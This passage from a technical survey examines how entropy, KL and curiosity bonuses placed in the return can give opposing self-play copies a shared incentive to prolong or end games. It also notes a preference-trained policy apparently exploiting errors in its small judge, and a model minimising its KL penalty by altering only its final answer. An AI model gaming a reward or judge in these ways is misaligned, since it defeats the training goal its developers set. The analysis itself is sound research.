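SACZero's correction would help only partly. Suppose entropy averages 0.9 across positions in training. After subtracting that average, a uniformly random move among four actions earns 0.01 × (1.386 − 0.9), or about 0.005, and 50 such moves earn 0.243. Seat 0 would then take the 0.5 and end the game. Length alone no longer adds reward, but the two seats can still gain together by steering toward positions with above-average entropy.

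With continuous actions, the players' shared interest in prolonging the game can also reverse, because a narrow enough continuous distribution has negative entropy. If a policy picks a number uniformly from an interval of width 0.4, its entropy is ln 0.4, or −0.92, which is about the target that Yu and colleagues set for each action dimension in the robot-arm tasks. When entropy is negative, the bonus becomes a penalty on every move, and both players gain by finishing early. Self-play with SAC could therefore encourage longer games at first and shorter ones later, though the later incentive would be weak if the entropy weight had become small by then.

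### Which algorithms use which form

A self-play system built on SAC has entropy in the return unless its builders take it out. Most game-playing agents trained with policy gradients use the other form. Yu and colleagues list A3C, MPO and PPO among the algorithms that use entropy only in the policy update. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the most common of these in self-play, and limits how far each update can move the policy. The loss in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a four-player card game, is typical:

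L = L_policy + c · L_value − β E[ H(π(· | o)) ]

L_policy contains the advantages, L_value trains the network's predictions of the return, c and β are weights, and o is what the player can observe. Training minimises L, so the minus sign favours higher entropy. The advantages are computed from the game's rewards alone. In a first run without the entropy term, the policy's entropy fell steadily throughout training. A moderate β kept the policy more random and improved its results.

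An algorithm's name suggests how the entropy bonus is applied but doesn't guarantee it. A programmer can add entropy to the rewards before passing them to PPO. PPO would then compute its advantages from the inflated rewards, and the endgame incentive would return.

### Why self-play benefits from entropy

Entropy is still useful in self-play, despite its effect in the endgame. In games with hidden information, a predictable policy is easy to exploit, and plain policy gradients tend to cycle or diverge, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Regularisation, meaning any term that keeps a policy near some fixed or slowly moving target, damps the cycling.

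Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an algorithm of this kind called magnetic mirror descent. At each step the new policy maximises

E[q(a)] − α KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ πₜ)

where q(a) is the value of action a, ρ is a fixed policy called the magnet, πₜ is the current policy and η is the step size. With a uniform magnet, the first KL term amounts to an entropy bonus. The second only keeps each step small.

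If both players in a matrix game follow this rule with a small enough η, their distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per step. The theorem allows η up to α/L², where L can be the largest absolute payoff. In the two-by-two game with payoffs of 2, −1, −1 and 1, L is 2, so the largest allowed η guarantees a reduction of 20% per step at α = 1 but only 0.25% at α = 0.1. At α = 0 there is no guarantee, and ordinary gradient steps are known to cycle or diverge.

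For games with many moves, the theorem requires the entropy at each position to be weighted by the seat's own contribution to the probability of reaching it. Most training code instead applies the update separately at each position. Sokota and colleagues didn't prove that this version converges, but in their experiments it converged to policies that balance value against entropy at every decision. On small games it performed about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving poker-like games. That method needs specialised components that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have.

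### A comparison over 7,000 training runs

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested whether ordinary policy gradients could match algorithms designed for such games. They wrote code that computes exact exploitability for five games: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see their opponent's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that its players can tell apart. Exploitability here is the average score of a best-responding opponent that plays each seat half the time, so 0 means nobody can beat the policy on average and 1 means the opponent always wins.

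The study compared seven algorithms. Three were general policy-gradient methods: PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent, implemented as PPO with an extra KL term in the loss. The other four came from the game-solving literature. For each game, the study ran every algorithm three times on each of 50 settings, then ran the best five settings ten more times each. This made 7,000 runs in total, each 10 million steps long. The policy-gradient methods did best and performed about equally well. Two of the specialised algorithms, NFSP and R-NaD, matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and the other two were mostly far behind.

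The weight of the entropy bonus had a large effect on exploitability. Averaged over the games, the policy-gradient methods were least exploitable with weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. This may be why PPO looked weak in earlier comparisons, where it often served as a baseline with settings carried over from single-player tasks.

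Rudolph and colleagues put the bonus in the loss. At these weights, putting it in the return instead would matter a great deal in a longer game. In the endgame, a weight of 0.05 would add 3.47 to each seat's return over 50 random moves, and a weight of 0.2 would add 13.9, while a certain win is worth only 1. A dead draw would give a seat a higher return than a certain win if it took 15 more of the seat's moves at 0.05, or four more at 0.2. A weight that produces a strong player when the bonus is in the loss could thus produce one that avoids winning when the bonus is in the reward.

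Their results don't test that prediction, because entropy stayed in the loss in all the PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent runs. R-NaD regularises through the reward, but it differs from PPO in too many other ways for its weaker results to count as evidence about where to put the regularisation. Rudolph and colleagues also qualify their ranking, noting that four of the five games are quite similar, that they tested only one representative of each specialised family, and that all the algorithms might have improved with longer training.

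### Annealed entropy in Stratego

Stratego is a much longer game. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the opponent's flag, learning what the opponent's pieces are mostly by fighting them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego agent trained by self-play. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in an opponent he knew wouldn't adapt. Training cost less than $8,000 and used about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash, an earlier Stratego agent from DeepMind.

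Its regularisers are in the loss. The network that chooses moves has a KL penalty toward a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. This is close to an entropy bonus, but it doesn't favour pieces with more legal moves. Sokota and colleagues call the penalty myopic, meaning that it concerns only the current decision. Finished training games averaged roughly 1,300 moves, or about 640 per seat. If a bonus with a weight of 0.01 were in the return instead, and entropy averaged 1 per move, each seat would receive about 6.4 per game, and the game's result would hardly matter.

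A second network arranges the pieces and has its own entropy term. It also predicts how much entropy the rest of the arrangement will contain, which suggests that early placements get credit for later randomness, as they would with a reward term. The opponent can't affect the amount of entropy, because every player places exactly 40 pieces in secret. The entropy of the arrangement is therefore an own-policy term, even though it builds up over 40 decisions. Entropy in the return becomes coupled when the opponent can influence later decisions, and a long series of decisions without that influence is harmless.

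Both weights and the size of the move network's updates shrink during training. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the regularisation too slowly left the agent's play underdeveloped. When they reduced it too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, but then its entropy collapsed, it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit.

Stalling also appeared in this work, though no bonus rewarded it. The website that hosted the match declares a draw after 200 moves without a battle. Training with a limit of 100 produced a stronger agent than training with 200, which the researchers think may be because the lower limit discouraged slow play. Human players also noticed that Ataraxos stalls aggressively when it is behind. A losing player has a good zero-sum reason to stall, since a draw is better than a loss and denies the opponent a win. Long games alone therefore don't show that two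 copies have found a common interest. It is stronger evidence when the seat in the better position prolongs the game, as seat 0 does in the endgame.

### When uniform randomness is the wrong target

An entropy bonus pulls the policy toward all actions equally, including those that are never worth playing. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) replaces this uniform target with a moving average of the network's past parameters. Its method, PPO-EMAg, adds a loss term that penalizes the policy for diverging from this averaged policy, and after each update the average moves a small step toward the current parameters. Actions that the policy has abandoned gradually disappear from the target, while those it keeps returning to, as a cycling policy does with rock, paper and scissors, remain.

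They compared it with PPO using an entropy bonus, also in the loss, under two schedules for reducing the weight. The basic games were rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, Kuhn poker, and a four-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. In a second set of games, players could also forfeit at every decision, which scored worse than any normal loss. In a third, the player had to walk across a small grid to the square for its chosen action before time ran out, or forfeit, so most sequences of steps were useless. The transformed games are still zero-sum. The table gives average exploitability over 24 runs with each method's best settings.

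| Game | Entropy bonus, linear schedule | Entropy bonus, power-law schedule | PPO-EMAg, final policy | PPO-EMAg, averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Rock-paper-scissors on a grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
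| Goofspiel on a grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

Maidment and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods in the basic rock-paper-scissors game. PPO-EMAg did better once the game had one useless action added, and its lead was largest in Goofspiel on a grid. In the grid version of rock-paper-scissors, a strong entropy bonus kept the policy wandering and forfeiting. Once the bonus was weak enough for the policy to reach the squares reliably, it was too weak to keep the policy mixing among the three actions, and the policy settled near one of them. PPO-EMAg kept its regularisation at full strength because the target no longer included forfeiting.

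The result is evidence against the uniform target more than against entropy bonuses, since PPO-EMAg's settings still included a small entropy bonus. All the methods had a fixed tuning budget, so a longer search might narrow the gaps. The games are also all far smaller than Stratego, where a nearly uniform target was good enough to beat the best human player.

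## KL penalties toward a reference model

PPO-EMAg pulls a policy toward an average of its past versions. Language-model training more often penalizes the policy for diverging from a fixed reference model. As with entropy, the effect on self-play depends on whether the penalty is included in the return. It also depends on whose text the model is responding to, because the divergence at each token is conditional on all the preceding text.

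### What each placement credits

If the penalty is in the return, each token carries its own small charge, while the score for the whole reply arrives only at the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. With γ = 1, the return for token t is

Gₜ = R − β Σₛ log( π(yₛ) / π_ref(yₛ) ), summed over s = t, t + 1, …

Here yₛ is the token at position s, and both probabilities are conditional on the text before it. The sum runs to the end of the reply.

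If the penalty is in the loss, the update is

E[ Σₜ ( R · ∇ log π(yₜ) − β ∇KLₜ ) ]

where KLₜ is the divergence between the two models at position t. This pulls the policy toward the reference at that position and gives earlier tokens neither credit nor blame.

Suppose a reply can open with a definition or an example, and both lead to equally good answers. For the rest of the reply, the policy matches the reference after the definition but diverges from it by a total of 5 nats (units of KL divergence with natural logarithms) after the example. With β = 0.01, a penalty in the return makes the example worth 0.05 less, so the policy learns to open with the definition. A penalty in the loss leaves the two openings equally good and pulls the later tokens toward the reference instead.

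Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the true gradient of a reply's total KL includes both the pull toward the reference model at each position and each token's effect on the KL at later positions. A token-level loss supplies at best the first. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them, and the divergence fell faster when the gradient included each token's effect on later ones.

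### Estimators

Engineers must also choose how to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. The log-ratio in the formula for Gₜ is the K1 estimator. A common alternative, K3, is r − 1 − log r, where r = π_ref(y)/π(y). In the earlier three-action example, K1 is 0.47 for the likely action and −0.92 for the others, while K3 is 0.10 and 0.58. Both average 0.19, but K3 is never negative and varies much less.

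An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. If K1 is in the loss, automatic differentiation turns it into ∇ log π(y), which averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The penalty then shows up in the training logs and adds noise, but it doesn't hold the policy near the reference. K3 in the loss does hold it there, though by minimising KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two models' roles reversed. Shah and colleagues compared all four combinations in training on mathematics problems:

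| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Credits earlier tokens | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the return | Correct | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | No | Often unstable |
| K3 in the return | Biased | Yes | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of the reversed KL at each token | No | Stable |

K1 in the return gave better models than the other stable combination. With β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. The gains for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend configurations with unbiased gradients as the default. The experiments are weaker evidence for using a penalty at all, since smaller values of β did better and a run on code reasoning did best with no penalty. Tang and Munos also found that the choice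 of estimator made little difference while the policy stayed close to the reference.

These studies trained one model at a time, with no opponent, so they couldn't measure a side effect that K1 in the return has in self-play. It gives each player an incentive to steer the game toward positions or text where the KL penalty is low. K3 in the loss, the combination that GRPO made popular, doesn't create this incentive.

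### The same pull at each move, the opposite pull on length

An entropy bonus equals a KL penalty toward uniform play up to a constant, and in the return that constant matters. With k available actions,

KL(π ‖ uniform) = Σₐ π(a) log( k · π(a) ) = ln k − H(π)

and therefore

αH(π) = α ln k − α KL(π ‖ uniform)

At any one position ln k is a constant, so the two terms have the same gradient there and are interchangeable as loss terms. When they are added to the return, the entropy bonus gives a seat α ln k more than the KL penalty does for each move the seat makes, and both seats influence how many moves that is.

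With 4 actions and α = 0.01, the entropy bonus adds between 0 and 0.0139 to a seat's total per move, while the KL penalty subtracts between 0 and 0.0139. The bonus therefore favours longer games and the penalty favours shorter ones. In the endgame where both seats preferred a dead draw to a decisive finish, replacing the bonus with the penalty would make playing on worth 0 to seat 0, so seat 0 would end the game.

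The penalty creates a shared interest of its own. Suppose seat 0 is in an even position. If the game continues, the expected result is 0, but competent play costs each seat 0.5 nats a move for 50 moves. At a coefficient of 0.01 that comes to 0.25. Seat 0 can also end the game now with a gamble that it wins 40% of the time and loses 60% of the time, for an expected −0.2. The table gives the payoffs to seat 0 and seat 1, holding the policies fixed:

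| Seat 0's choice | Result alone | With the KL penalty | With the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the game now | −0.2, 0.2 | −0.2, 0.2 | −0.2, 0.2 |
| Play on | 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.443, 0.443 |

With the penalty, playing on in an even game is worth −0.25 to each seat, so seat 0 prefers the losing gamble. Taking it gains seat 0 0.05 and seat 1 0.45 relative to playing on. With the entropy bonus, for the same moves and coefficient, playing on is worth 0.443 to each seat, and seat 0 would refuse even a favourable gamble worth 0.4. The two values of playing on differ by 50 × 0.01 × ln 4.

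Ending the game early is also easier to sustain than a truce. Two seats that prolong a dead draw rely on each other not to attack, and the incentive to attack grows as the remaining bonuses run out. Once a seat ends the game, the other has no later move with which to exploit it. If the rules allow an immediate draw by agreement, both seats should take it, since 0 is better than −0.25. If the only quick exits are losing gambles that either seat can take, each seat prefers that the other take one, as in the game of chicken.

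The KL coefficient matters as much as the entropy coefficient. At 0.05, playing on lowers each seat's return by 1.25, so resigning an even game for −1 gives a higher expected return than continuing. Rudolph and colleagues found that weights from 0.05 to 0.2 produced the least exploitable policies when entropy was in the loss, where a KL penalty toward uniform play would have had the same effect. Moving that penalty into the return with the same weight could produce an agent that resigns.

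An entropy bonus also differs from a KL penalty toward a uniform reference when the number of legal moves varies. Maximum entropy is 1.39 nats with 4 moves and 3.69 with 40, so an entropy bonus in the return rewards reaching positions with more moves. The KL penalty for uniformly random play is zero in both cases.

In language-model training, the same effect appears as a bias toward short answers. A penalty summed over L tokens has an effective strength of βL, as *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) notes, and can favour shorter outputs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that longer sequences accumulate disproportionately more KL. One remedy is to divide the penalty by the number of tokens, but using this average in the return lets the policy lower its penalty by padding. If a 200-token reply has 10 nats of divergence, adding 200 tokens that match the reference halves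 the penalty. The effect of dividing by length also depends on which quantity is divided. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) examines a squared loss whose error contains the summed log-ratio, and dividing that loss by the response's length still allows the sum inside it to grow.

### Game agents anchored to human play

The reference need not be uniform. Researchers working on the board game Diplomacy used an imitation of human players instead. Seven players issue orders to their armies and fleets at the same time, and in the no-press version they can't talk to one another. A network trained to predict human moves often plays worse than the humans it imitates. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) combined such a network with search. In its method, piKL, player i looks for a policy that maximises

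E[Q(a)] − λ KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where Q(a) is the expected value of an action, τᵢ is the human-imitation policy, called the anchor, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Against fixed opponents, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τᵢ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). For example, suppose the anchor chooses a usual move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual move is worth 0.05 more. With λ = 0.1, the player chooses the unusual move 15% of the time. With λ = 0.02 it does so 58% of the time, and with λ = 0.001 almost always.

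The experiments measured how well each agent predicted human moves in 226 games and its score over 700 games against the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the anchor and scored much higher. With λ = 0.001, it outperformed search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction. Part of the gain in score may come from the choice of opponent, since an agent that expects human-like play is well prepared for an imitation of humans.

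*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) extended the idea to reinforcement learning. When the penalty covers only the current decision, it is an own-policy term, because rivals can't change how far a player's orders diverge from that player's anchor. If the value estimates also included penalties from later turns, the term would be coupled. The Diplomacy results can't show whether a penalty gives players a common interest, because in a seven-player game some players already gain by working together against others.

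### Two answers to the same prompt

The language-model method closest to these games trains a model to write answers that people prefer to a rival's. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) starts from a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Each player answers the prompt without seeing the other's answer. A player's payoff is the probability that its answer is preferred, so the two payoffs always add up to 1. Preferences can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, so Munos and colleagues look for an equilibrium instead of giving each answer a single score.

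They add a KL penalty toward a reference model and keep the total constant by cross-subtraction, which subtracts each seat's own divergence from its return and adds the rival's. Each seat continues only the prompt and its own earlier tokens, so nothing it writes can change the rival's answer. The penalty is therefore an own-policy term, even when an answer has hundreds of tokens and the penalty is in the return.

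Without the credit, the total varies. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a loss for each policy that includes only its own penalty. When a policy plays itself, this loss is ½ + λKL, so the two copies' losses add up to 1 + 2λKL. Both copies would have a lower loss if they stayed at the reference, where the penalty is zero.

For example, suppose a polished answer beats a plain one 80% of the time. The plain answer is what the reference would write, and the polished one diverges by 1 nat, which costs 0.1 at a coefficient of 0.1. One seat's payoffs are:

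| | Rival writes a plain answer | Rival writes a polished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seat writes a plain answer | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Seat writes a polished answer | 0.7 | 0.4 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. A seat gains 0.2 by polishing whatever its rival does, but if both polish, each gets 0.4 instead of 0.5. The four-term check on the totals gives 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.8 = 0. Ordinary per-seat training leads both seats to polish, as the designers want, and the penalty only limits how far they go. An update that pooled the two payoffs would keep both seats at the reference, so the model would learn nothing about what people prefer.

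The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the KL term makes each seat's payoff strictly concave in its own policy. A mixture of two different policies therefore has a higher payoff than the average of their payoffs, so no seat can have two best responses.

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, tested how much the penalty helps by adding one to the loss of SPPO, a self-play method that has no penalty toward the reference. Under certain assumptions, training still converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 60,000 prompts, with a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters as the judge. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with a baseline's and adjusts for length.

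| Training iteration | No penalty | KL penalty | KL penalty in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 25.5% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 28.5% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

Further training without the KL penalty didn't close the gap, since the best of nine iterations reached only 29.2%. Tang and colleagues think the policy was exploiting errors in the small judge, and that keeping it close to the reference model limited this. Answers were also more varied with the penalty.

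A stronger penalty on the usual KL went with longer answers, while a stronger penalty on the reversed KL, which swaps the two policies, went with shorter ones. Answer length therefore didn't follow the rule that a summed KL penalty favours short text. A KL penalty's effect on length also depends on what the reference model would write and what the judge rewards.

A KL penalty can depend only on a player's own policy even over many turns. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) had a teacher model hold a whole conversation with a simulated student, and a judge compared it with one that a rival teacher had held separately. They prove that a conversation's total KL is the expected sum of the divergences at each turn. Their value function includes the penalties from later turns, so a teacher can learn to guide its student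 toward topics on which the teacher stays near the reference. The rival can't affect the resulting reduction in the penalty because it takes no part in the conversation.

### When one seat's text is the other's input

A KL penalty in the return becomes a coupled term when the seats write to each other. Seat i's expected added term is

bᵢ = −β Σₛ d(s) KL( πᵢ(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s) )

where s is now the text so far, the sum covers the points where seat i writes the next token, and d(s) is how often the conversation reaches that text. Both seats' messages affect d(s).

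In the simplest case, one player writes a prompt and the other answers it, as in the red-teaming game of Liu, Jiang and colleagues. If the answer has 200 tokens and diverges from the reference model by 0.05 nats per token, its total divergence is 10 nats. With a coefficient of 0.01, the player who answers receives a penalty of 0.1. The prompt writer can influence this penalty by choosing the question. A question that needs only 20 tokens to answer reduces the penalty to 0.01 at the same divergence per token. The penalty can be as small for a long answer if training has barely changed the model's behaviour on that question.

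The author has no direct reason to reduce the replier's penalty, because its own penalty is already settled when the prompt ends. If anything, it benefits from increasing the replier's penalty. With results of +1 and −1, a penalty of 0.1 equals 5 percentage points of winning probability. If a careful answer adds 0.1 to the replier's penalty but improves its chances by less than 5 points, the replier does better with an answer close to the reference, and the author wins more often. The author can therefore gain by asking questions that the replier can answer well only by moving far from the reference. The penalty term couples the two players, but here it adds to the conflict between them.

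A programming choice can turn this into a shared interest. If the code stores the prompt and the answer as one sequence and sums the KL penalties over every later token, including the other seat's, the author's return includes the replier's 0.1 penalty. Training then rewards the author for writing easy prompts. To prevent this, each seat's sum has to include only the tokens that seat wrote.

When the seats take turns, no such mistake is necessary, because each seat's message also affects what it will have to write later. Suppose two copies debate, and after seat 0's opening each will write four more messages of 200 tokens. Seat 0 can open with a technical argument that gives it a small advantage, for an expected result of 0.1. On this topic, both copies diverge from the reference by 0.05 nats per token. Or it can open with a familiar argument that gives no advantage, after which both diverge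 by only 0.01 nats per token. At a coefficient of 0.01, leaving aside the opening itself, the payoffs are:

| Seat 0's opening | Seat 0 | Seat 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical argument | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 | −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Familiar argument | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.16 |

Seat 0 gives up its advantage and still gains 0.22, while seat 1 gains 0.42. If either seat can end the debate early without lowering its expected result, both also save the remaining 0.08.

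The arrangement is weakest near the end. When a seat has one message left to write, switching to the technical topic adds only 0.08 to its penalty, so switching is worthwhile if the expected advantage is greater than 0.08. A seat may switch first if another seat is likely to switch, as with the truce in the dead draw.

With the same penalty in the loss, seat 0's return contains only the result, and the technical opening is better by 0.1.

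The strength of these incentives depends on β. Shah and colleagues used values from 0.05 to 1 in their main experiments and 0.005 in highly asynchronous runs, which train on samples from older versions of the policy. Tang and Munos used 0.001 in one comparison. The penalty on the 200-token answer would be 0.5 at β = 0.05 and 0.01 at β = 0.001. These β values come from training on mathematics, where a correct answer scores 1. SPIRAL does have two seats writing in turn, but it set its KL coefficients to zero, so its copies had no penalty to reduce.

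None of these experiments showed two copies jointly lowering their KL penalties, and most could not have. Shah and colleagues and Tang and Munos trained models without opponents, and in the preference games neither player sees what the other writes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives the closest result, a theoretical argument about a single model whose reward depends only on whether its final answer agrees with the majority of its own samples. Changing the reasoning incurs a KL penalty at many tokens, while changing the answer incurs one at only a few, so the model can raise its reward with the least penalty by changing the answer and leaving the reasoning near the reference. This is a reason to expect a model to limit its own penalty, but the case for two copies doing so jointly rests on the formulas and has no direct experimental support here.

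## Curiosity bonuses, length terms and intermediate rewards

A curiosity bonus is normally a coupled term, like a per-turn penalty and most intermediate rewards, because both sides' moves determine which situations come up. In one experiment with a curiosity bonus, both sides of a game kept play going, although a single network controlled both. There is no such experiment for KL penalties.

### Curiosity on both paddles

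Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for reaching situations that they predicted badly. A second network, the predictor, learns alongside the policy. It takes the current observation xₜ and the action aₜ and predicts what comes next. The reward is the squared prediction error:

rₜ = ‖ f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

Here f is the predictor's output, and φ is a network that condenses the next observation, such as a screen image, into a list of numbers. The error is usually large in places the agent has rarely visited, and it shrinks as the predictor learns.

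The study covered 54 environments, mostly Atari games, and gave the agents no reward other than the curiosity bonus. It also hid the end of each episode from them, because knowing when an episode ends can reveal part of the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. With the end hidden, losing the game took the agent back to the start, which earned little bonus because the agent had seen it many times and could predict it well. The agents therefore still learned to stay alive.

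One of the environments was two-player Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball and loses the point by missing it. To see what would happen without the game's built-in opponent, Burda and colleagues used curiosity to train the players on both sides. The rallies grew longer during training. Eventually they exceeded the number of steps the Atari emulator could handle, and it began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the players' moves.

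The experiment shows that a curiosity bonus can favour keeping the ball in play over ending the point. It doesn't show that two opponents would cooperate to do so, because one network moved both paddles to maximise a single return. There was also no reward for winning a point, so the experiment didn't test the bonus against an incentive to win.

The bonus needed to make a player prolong a rally depends on what the player gives up by playing on. In separate tests on Atari games with sparse rewards, Burda and colleagues added a curiosity bonus to the game's reward with a weight of 0.01, and scores improved in four of five games. Suppose that, with this weight, each step of a rally adds 0.005 to each player's return, and that winning is worth 1. A player who could win at once but plays on to a draw needs more than 200 further steps to come out ahead. A player who expects to be just as likely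 to win later gives up nothing by waiting, so any bonus favours delay.

A curiosity bonus doesn't necessarily fade as its predictor improves. Burda and colleagues divided the rewards by a running estimate of how much the returns vary. If all the errors halve, this estimate eventually halves too, so the bonus ends up about the same size.

### When the opponent is the surprise

Prediction-error bonuses also reward randomness that learning cannot remove. Burda and colleagues showed this in a maze with a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. The television drastically slowed the agent's progress toward the goal, although the agent still learned to reach it in some long runs.

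In self-play, the opponent can have the same effect as the television. If both seats move at once, each seat's predictor receives that seat's action as input but not the opponent's. Suppose the reward in rock-paper-scissors is the surprise −log p, where p is the probability that a perfect predictor gave to what happened. The average surprise is then the entropy of the opponent's policy, which is highest for an even mix and zero if the opponent always plays rock.

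This form of curiosity rewards a seat for the other seat's randomness, whereas an entropy bonus rewards it for its own. In a single round, a seat can't raise its own bonus. Over many moves, it can steer toward positions where the opponent has no reason to play predictably, and the opponent benefits from doing the same. Both would benefit from reaching the dead draw in the entropy example. The Pong agent probably didn't have this source of surprise, because it chose the moves for both paddles itself.

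Later methods are designed to reward learning instead of surprise. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a bonus should separate what the agent doesn't yet know from what is random, and should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. In *Wonder Wins Ways*, Pan, Liu and Wang (2025) study groups of agents that can't communicate. Their method uses what the other agents seem to be doing to filter out noisy surprise.

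*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) applies the idea to a game with an opponent, played over several matches. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the game's hidden parameters and receives a bonus when its uncertainty falls:

β(k) · [ H(qₜ₋₁) − H(qₜ) ]

Here qₜ is the agent's belief after step t, H is its entropy, and β(k) is a weight that decreases with each match k. A similar term rewards the agent for working out where certain objects are.

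This bonus can't grow without limit as the match gets longer, because the differences summed over a match cancel to leave only the starting entropy minus the final entropy. For example, an agent unsure which of two equally likely possibilities is true can earn at most 0.69 times the weight by finding out, however long that takes. The opponent can still affect the bonus by hiding or revealing information, so the term is coupled, but two copies of the agent couldn't keep collecting it by prolonging a dead position.

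Single-agent experiments suggest that even an ordinary curiosity bonus can pull an agent away from its task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, report that agents on easy Atari games keep exploring even when the game's own reward would be enough to learn from. Their method lowers the weight of the bonus when exploration isn't needed and raises it when it is. They found consistent gains across 61 games. With two players the distraction could be worse, because each player's exploration may add to the other's bonus.

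In cooperative settings, designers sometimes want agents to help each other explore. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024) rewards every agent with the sum of all agents' novelty, plus a term that encourages coordination. If opponents shared this sum, each would have a direct reason to help the other explore.

### Exploration in the theory of zero-sum games

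The common interest created by exploration bonuses also appears in mathematical work on zero-sum games. A standard way to explore is optimism: the learner treats each untested action as if it were as good as the data allow. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, apply this to both players of a game with simultaneous moves. If Q is the estimated value of a pair of actions to seat 0, and m is the margin of uncertainty around it, the two optimistic payoffs are

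seat 0: Q + m

seat 1: −Q + m

When each seat adds a margin m to its payoff estimate, the two optimistic estimates add up to 2m, so both seats gain from trying a pair of actions they know little about. Suppose each seat has two actions, every estimate is 0, and only one of the four pairs is untested, with a margin of 0.3. The total is 0.6 for that pair and 0 for the others, so the four-term check gives 0.6 and the bonus is a coupled term. This problem does not arise when the players take turns, because only one player chooses at a time and only that player needs an optimistic estimate.

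Xie and colleagues accept the general-sum game as an intermediate step. At each point they compute a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that neither player could improve on by deciding in advance to ignore it. They prove that the combined exploitability, summed over T steps, grows no faster than about √T, so its average goes to zero. The proof assumes rewards and transitions have a known linear form. The shared bonus does no lasting harm because the margins shrink as the data accumulate.

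Another approach keeps exploration out of the final objective. *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (Martin and Sandholm, 2020) studies a setting where one algorithm controls both players during a learning phase whose rewards don't count, then has to produce a strategy with low exploitability. One of the two best methods repeatedly sampled a possible game from its current beliefs and played that game's equilibrium. The two players can cooperate freely while exploring because the algorithm computes the final strategy from what it has learned about the payoffs. Ordinary self-play lacks this separation because the network that explores is also the one deployed.

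*Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) looks for methods that need no bonus term, because the best bonuses for small games rely on tables of states and actions and don't carry over to neural networks.

### Charges and payments for each turn

A simpler way for both seats to gain together is to change the length of the game. If each seat is penalized c for every turn it takes, and each takes T turns, the penalties total −2cT, so both have a reason to finish early. If each seat instead receives c per turn for surviving, both have a reason to continue, as they do with an entropy bonus in the return.

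Suppose seat 1 is losing in the running example. If it plays on, it has a 10% chance of winning, and each seat will take 30 more turns. Each turn carries a penalty of 0.01.

| Seat 1's choice | Seat 0 | Seat 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
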